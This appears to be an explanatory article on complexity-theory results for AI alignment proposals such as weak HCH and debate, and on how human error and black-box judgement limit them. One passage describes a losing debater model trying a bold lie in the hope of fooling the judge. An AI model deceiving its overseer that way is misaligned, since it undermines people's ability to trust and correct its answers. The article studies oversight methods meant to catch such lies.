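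Another reader replied that this objection assumes PSPACE is larger than P. Hubinger's stronger EXP theorem strengthens the objection for weak HCH by removing the need for that assumption, since EXP is provably larger than P.

The claim about machines isn't literally true, because an ordinary laptop can run an exponential-time algorithm. On most inputs, though, it would take longer than a human lifetime to finish. The first reader explained that "can" meant "can in practice".

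### Analogies and ideal limits

Another reply rejected the literal reading. If people can solve every problem in P and machines can solve nothing else, then no machine can solve a problem that people can't. One of the two assumptions must be false, and this commenter rejected the one about people. The commenter could solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses from a certain NP-complete class (among the hardest in NP), but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.

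On this view, P stands for what a person can do unaided, and the larger classes stand for what the person can do with a model's help. The objection would then have to assume that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much harder to believe. The first reader still thought AI could give at most a polynomial speedup over people.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, accepted that the theorems don't apply directly, because real models won't reach optimal loss and real people can't solve every problem in P. He still considered them a worthwhile check, and compared them to a proof that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Engineers will break those conditions, but Shah has much more faith in an algorithm that began with such a proof than in one that didn't.

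Comparing Hubinger's theorem to a convergence proof slightly overstates what the theorem shows. A convergence proof shows that an algorithm reaches the best policy, given enough data and computing power. Hubinger's theorem shows what the best M would answer, but not whether training would produce that M.

Hubinger wrote that he had assumed what he needed to make the proofs work, and that they could reasonably be interpreted as "something like analogies" for how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news, because researchers could look for guarantees that, unlike the EXP theorem, hold away from the optimum.

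### Growth and fixed sizes

Another commenter couldn't see an obvious link between complexity classes and real AI. A complexity class describes how the work grows as inputs get longer without limit, whereas any real system has a fixed number of bits. For instance, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is exponential, but at n = 10 the polynomial algorithm needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps and the exponential one needs only 1,024.

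Whether a problem is in P also doesn't depend on how hard it is to find the algorithm. The commenter's example is a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The program runs in constant time, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find the proof. Similarly, an AI might do something useful by inventing a fast way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine, but if the method runs in polynomial time, the problem was already in P before the AI found it.

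This objection applies in particular to the definition of "accesses". H may use a different strategy for each problem, and in Hubinger's proof the strategy contains the transition table of a Turing machine that solves the problem. Somebody must therefore already know a correct algorithm, and weak HCH provides the time to run it.

That assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because the algorithm can be crude. Suppose people can write down an exact test for a good turbine design. T can then apply the test to every design that fits in n characters. This takes exponential time, which the theorem allows, and nobody has to know how to design turbines. But if people can't say exactly what they are looking for, as with a fair law or a safe AI system, they have no such T to simulate.

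### Simulating a machine or playing chess

One commenter found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the proof for debate because his rely on simulating Turing machines, which nobody expects people to do in practice. In the debate proof, two players narrow down a disagreement, which resembles the reason for expecting debate to reward honesty.

Hubinger explained in the post that he did everything with Turing machines because he isn't a complexity theorist and didn't feel sure enough of the standard hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP. He suspected that many of the proofs were uglier than they needed to be.

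The theorem can be proved using chess instead of Turing machines. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is one of the hardest problems in EXP, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any EXP problem into a chess position. So it's enough to give H a strategy for chess. The strategy below isn't Hubinger's.

H receives a position and a number i, and has to say whether White can force checkmate within i moves, counting both players' moves:

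- If White has already checkmated Black, H answers "yes".
- If i is 0, or the game has ended in any other way, H answers "no".
- Otherwise, H asks M about the position after each legal move, with i − 1 in place of i. If it's White's turn, H answers "yes" if at least one reply is "yes". If it's Black's turn, H answers "yes" only if all the replies are.

If White can force a win, she can do so in fewer moves than there are possible positions, so H starts with i set to the number of possible positions. On an ordinary board, that number has about 70 digits. The position and the number both fit on a page, and there are only polynomially many legal moves. Because i falls by one each time, no question leads back to itself.

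This is roughly how a chess player thinks ahead, so the mismatch with human work is smaller than the Turing machine proof suggests. Some mismatch remains because a real player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position by experience, while H must follow every line to its end to guarantee a correct answer.

### When people make mistakes

The proof also needs every answer along the way to be right. Suppose each answer people give in a chain has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. In a chain of a billion steps, they will make a thousand errors on average, and the chance that they make none is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

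A single error can make the final answer wrong. In the relay that checks for an even number of 1s, this happens if one person writes "odd so far" instead of "even so far" and everyone afterwards works perfectly. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong symbol in a cell that the machine never reads again. But the EXP strategy needs answers about neighbouring cells as well as the head, so people have more chances to make mistakes.

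The risk of error depends on the depth of the debate. The prime-counting debate needs only a hundred rounds to cover 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. At one error per million rounds, about one debate in 10,000 contains an error, although the debaters still have to know the right counts.

If errors were independent, a few voters per question would make the long chain reliable. Each person could put every question to three others and go with the majority. A majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about three times in a trillion. Over a billion steps, the expected number of errors would fall from a thousand to 0.003. Eleven voters per question would be enough even for a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

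But HCH consists of copies of one person. If that person misreads a question, every copy given the same question is likely to misread it the same way and vote for the same wrong answer. A trained M has the same problem with any mistake it has learned. Voting would help only if the voters made different mistakes, for example because they were different people or saw the question in different forms.

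Ought concluded that reliability has to grow with capability, because each additional call to a human makes it more likely that at least one fails. It suggested keeping every piece of work open after the first answer, so that later workers could correct it and the system could flag everything that depended on the old answer for review. Ought did not settle exactly how this would improve reliability.

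Ought also worried that the work as a whole might go wrong in ways no individual could notice, even if everyone acted sensibly on the question they saw. It proposed a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data that workers can inspect piece by piece, but conceded that this might require the same ability to reason about large computations that the tree was supposed to provide.

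Replacing a person with an algorithm hides another risk. A losing debater might try a bold lie, hoping the judge will believe it. This can work against a person who sometimes slips, but a fixed algorithm doesn't have occasional lapses. Irving pointed out that the polynomial-time judge therefore can't represent the difference between training methods that encourage such gambles and ones that don't.

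He nevertheless thinks that complexity classes are useful *because* people are unreliable. Other things being equal, he expects a method that reaches a higher class to better help people notice what is wrong with a model. But weak HCH's exponentially long chains also give errors more room to accumulate.

### Human judgement as a black box

In June 2025, the UK AI Security Institute proposed that theorems of this kind should relativise, which means they should remain true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. It proposed this because we can ask a person whether an essay is fair and get an answer, but we can't write out the circuit in their head that produced it.

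The test matters because some famous proofs fail it. Without a black box, a single model that may be lying can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 0 for false and 1 for true. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 15 and −7 at x = 3 and y = 5.

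The checker asks the model about such values, chosen at random. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost always shows. (The actual proof uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

If part of the formula is a person's judgement, the checker can't carry out the test. The person can say whether a plan is acceptable when x is true or when x is false, but there is no answer for x = 3. Theorists have proved that with a randomly chosen black box, a single model almost certainly can't reach all of PSPACE.

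Debate between two competing models has no such trouble. Alice and Bob choose ordinary true-or-false values, and H plugs them in and consults the black box where necessary. The Institute made the same comparison for two larger classes:

| Class | What is enough without a black box | What is enough with one |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One model | Two competing models |
| NEXP | Two models that may collude but can't talk to each other | Two competing models that can be cross-examined |
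| RE | Two such models that share entangled quantum particles | Two competing models with pointers to data of any size |

RE, which is larger than R, contains every problem for which a program can eventually confirm each "yes", even if it runs forever when the answer is "no". The Institute included the last row to complete the pattern and called all of it "very silly", since no computer will have an unlimited internal state. The proof that strong HCH accesses R also relies on pointers to unlimited data, so the same criticism applies to that proof, though not to weak HCH.

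The Institute's test can be applied to Hubinger's EXP theorem, though the Institute didn't do so. Suppose the Turing machine T can consult a black box by writing a question on its tape and getting back "yes" or "no". The H that simulates this step needs to know T's question. If the question has polynomial length, H can ask M for its symbols one at a time, put the question to the black box and continue with the answer. H's work remains polynomial and the induction on the step number is unchanged, so the theorem still holds.

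If T's question is exponentially long, the proof fails, and no other strategy would work either. Suppose two black boxes give the same answers to all short questions but different answers to a string of 2ⁿ ones. T has time to write out that string and ask about it, but nobody in weak HCH can. Both black boxes therefore lead to the same training targets and the same optimal models, so those models must be wrong about at least one of the black boxes.

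This matters little for human judgement, since no person could read such a question anyway. A huge database isn't a problem either, because the address of an entry is short. But weak HCH can't provide one person's overall impression of something far too long to read. It can only combine judgements about the parts, using rules that somebody has written down.

The Institute considers relativising a necessary condition, but one that doesn't show a method will work. A black box represents the limits of human intuition, but these theorems still assume models with no limits of their own.

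### Models with limited computing power

If we drop that assumption and require M to run in polynomial time, every problem it solves is in P by definition. Weak HCH, debate and plain imitation are then all in the same class, so Hubinger's list can't be used to rank them. Theorists who want to say something about limited models therefore have to compare the resources each method needs.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras did this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In the original version of debate, an honest debater may need exponential time to work out what to say. In the new version, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to defend the correct result of a computation that takes T steps, some of which may call on human judgement. For a million steps, that is about 20 million. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

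This works only for computations that the honest model could carry out. If T is exponential, so is T log T, and the hardest problems in EXP remain out of reach. With this restriction, the theorem's guarantee applies to models that people might be able to build.

The 2026 result about judges who read only about log n bits concerns the judge's effort instead, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues again let the debaters be all-powerful. They also calculate exactly how many bits the judge must read when a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer. The judge reads Bob's pointer to a faulty gate and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. This takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

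The judge can't read much less than that. If the judge reads ℓ bits, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ positions, even if each bit determines where to look next. For the verdict to depend on all n bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits, or ten for a 1,024-bit question.

A judge who reads about log n bits can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that can depend only on the question's length. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't help. It would also be hard to prove that any problem in P needs much more reading. A proof that a problem in P needs log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates, and the best such bound known for an explicit problem is about 5n.

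With so little to read, the judge has few opportunities for error, though the debaters' errors still count.

*How to Avoid Debate*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, drops the second debater. Debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, but these assumptions may both fail in practice. The paper returns to proofs by a single model and makes them work with a black box in two special cases, with a manageable workload for both the model and the checker.

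In one case, the black box is a polynomial of low degree, so it has values at points like x = 3. We have no particular reason to expect human judgement to be such a polynomial. The other, more promising case covers computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

Suppose a person would call 70% of a million reviews fair. The answer to "Are most of the reviews fair?" is robust, because misjudging a few thousand of them wouldn't change it. But misjudging a single review would reverse the answer to "Is the number of fair reviews even?" Hubinger's strategy can answer both questions, but only if M makes no mistakes that affect the result.
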